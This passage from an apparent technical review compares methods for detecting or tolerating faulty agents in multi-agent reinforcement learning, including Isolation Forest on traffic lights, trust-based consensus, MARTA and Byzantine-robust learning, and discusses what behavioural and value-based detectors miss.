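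The detector uses a map of each light's behaviour and a measure of how strongly the light responds to its neighbours. To build the map, Murimi sorts all traffic situations into eight types and records how each light moves from one combination of situation and action to the next. A light stuck on one phase produces a very simple map.

A standard method, Isolation Forest, is then used to find unusual lights. It repeatedly splits the group at random values of these features and flags as suspicious any light that ends up alone after few splits. It needs no record of normal behaviour, but it works only if most lights are healthy and behave alike.

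No signal was best for every fault. For each fault, the table gives the method with the highest AUC, averaged over the three shares of faulty lights. AUC is the chance that a faulty light ranks as more suspicious than a healthy one.

| Fault | Best with 25 lights | AUC | Best with 100 lights | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted queue counts | Weighted sum of behaviour and listening scores | 0.752 | Outlier test on observations | 0.628 |
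| Random sensor noise | Behaviour map alone | 0.541 | Outlier test on observations | 0.607 |
| Stuck on one phase | Both kinds of evidence in one Isolation Forest | 0.592 | Both kinds of evidence in one Isolation Forest | 0.905 |
| Several lights force the same phase | Consistency of messages | 0.608 | Both kinds of evidence in one Isolation Forest | 0.889 |

On the small grid, the weighted sum was best at finding inverted counts but did worse than guessing on stuck lights. Its AUC for stuck lights was only 0.364, so it tended to rank healthy lights as more suspicious than faulty ones. An Isolation Forest that used both kinds of evidence was steadier, with an average AUC of 0.581 on the small grid and 0.727 on the large one. The AUC was probably higher on the large grid because a larger group gives a clearer picture of what is normal.

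The highest AUC was 0.982, with 10 of the 100 lights faulty. But the detector was given the share of faulty lights in the tests, so it always flagged the right number. Even so, about two of the ten lights it flagged at this fault level were healthy. In real use, it would also have to estimate how many lights to flag.

Murimi also tried cutting the communication links to flagged lights. This did not reliably improve traffic, and in one test with random noise it made traffic significantly worse. Acting on a flag may therefore be unwise even if flags are usually right, particularly if the system depends on the flagged agent's information.

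### Coping without naming anyone

Some methods are judged by whether the group still does its job, not by whether they identify the faulty agents. In *Trust-based Consensus in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Fung, Hailes and colleagues, 2022), agents learn which neighbours to trust. Each agent on a square grid holds a 0 or a 1, and the group should agree on 1. Faulty agents always send 0. In each round, a working agent picks a value at random from its own and those of the neighbours it trusts. It then uses Q-learning to decide whether to start or stop trusting a neighbour. Its reward is +1 if it and all its neighbours hold 1, and −1 otherwise.

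In tests with 9 and 16 agents, of which 25% to 100% were working, more of the working agents ended up with the right value than when all agents trusted each other. But the working agents were poor at telling which neighbours were faulty, and they often distrusted working ones. An agent can do well in this task without identifying faulty neighbours, because if it ignores all its neighbours, it keeps its own starting value, which was correct 70% to 100% of the time.

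The reward may also have made identification hard to learn. Taken literally, it can never be positive for an agent with a faulty neighbour, because that neighbour always holds 0. The agent gets −1 whether or not it trusts the neighbour, so it can't learn from the reward which to do. Computing the reward also requires someone to know the right answer during training.

*Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents MARTA, a method that makes agents fail during training so that the rest of the team learns to cope. MARTA adds two learners to the training. A "Switcher" chooses which agent should fail and when, and an "Adversary" then makes that agent act either randomly or as harmfully as possible.

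The Switcher receives a fixed penalty for each failure it causes, so it learns to cause failures only where they hurt the team enough to outweigh the penalty. If the team would lose 5 points from a failure at a junction and 0.5 from one on an open road, a penalty of 1 makes only the first worthwhile. Without a penalty, the Switcher could cause failures everywhere, and the team would become too cautious.

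Teams trained this way earned more reward when agents failed, but the gains varied widely. In a StarCraft battle with three agents, the average reward more than doubled. With eight agents it rose by 9% to 10%, perhaps because a larger team depends less on any one member. In a traffic task the gain was 11% with one learning algorithm and 38% with another. Each average comes from only three training runs. In one of the three-agent comparisons, the standard deviation across the ordinary runs was larger than their average, which makes that gain uncertain.

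MARTA uses no detector once training ends, so it can't wrongly flag an honest agent, but it also can't identify which robot needs repair. It protects against wrong actions, while the faulty agents in the 2019 scheme cause harm through the values they report.

*Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) also avoids identifying the compromised agents, but its learner learns during the attack. A fixed group of compromised agents can replace the actions that a central policy assigns to them, and the learner looks for a policy that works well despite this. The central policy makes this setting very different from one in which agents learn and vote independently.

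In Kazari and Dán's method, each agent keeps an estimate of which teammate is compromised, if any, and how harmful it is. The agents adjust their behaviour to this estimate without ever making a final accusation. The method assumes at most one compromised agent. It was tested in a StarCraft battle against an adversary that was trained to minimise the team's reward and that the team had not met in training. The team won 72% of its games with the estimate and 33% without it, so information about who is faulty can be useful even when it is too uncertain to justify removing anyone.

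### What each kind of evidence misses

An agent can act normally while reporting false values. For example, it might walk straight to the goal but report zero for every move. Its teammates would predict all its movements correctly, so a behavioural detector would not flag it. Comparing values could expose it if the comparison checks for reports that are too low and the gap is larger than the margin.

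An agent can also behave badly while reporting correct values. Q-learning estimates the value of an action assuming the agent chooses well from the next step on, whatever it does next. A robot with a faulty wheel that often sends it the wrong way can therefore still learn correct values, as long as it records the moves it really makes. A vote on its reported values would not flag it, but a teammate watching it would soon notice the problem.

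Private rewards are less of a problem for a detector that compares an agent's behaviour with its past behaviour. An honest agent with unusual rewards behaves unusually all the time, so its behaviour matches its record. But an agent that was already faulty when its teammates built the record also matches it. This detector would therefore also miss the lie described in the previous section, in which an agent acts throughout as if it had different rewards.

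These detectors are hard to use in the 2019 scheme mainly because they need a record of behaviour, and agents that are still learning have no settled behaviour to record. In the published grid test, the agents began by moving entirely at random, so there was nothing to predict. Later, an agent that had just found the goal would change its route and look abnormal. The vote similarly penalises the agent that learns first. Retraining the predictors often would reduce these false alarms, but a fault that developed slowly would then become part of the record.

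One possible check, which is a suggestion and not a published method, compares an agent's reported values with its actions and needs no record. An honest agent usually takes the action it rates highest. If a robot reports 0.9 for "left" and 0.3 for "right" but keeps going right, either its reports or its actions are wrong. By the end of the grid test, only one move in a thousand was random. With four possible moves, an honest agent would then depart from its top-rated move at least twice in only about one of every 40,000 ten-step windows. Early in training, when all moves were random, it would depart three quarters of the time, and the check would be useless.

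The check would also miss some serious faults. An agent that follows its own frozen table acts consistently with its reports. So does an agent that adds the same amount to every value it reports, because this leaves their order unchanged. Such inflated reports can still keep honest agents from reaching the goal.
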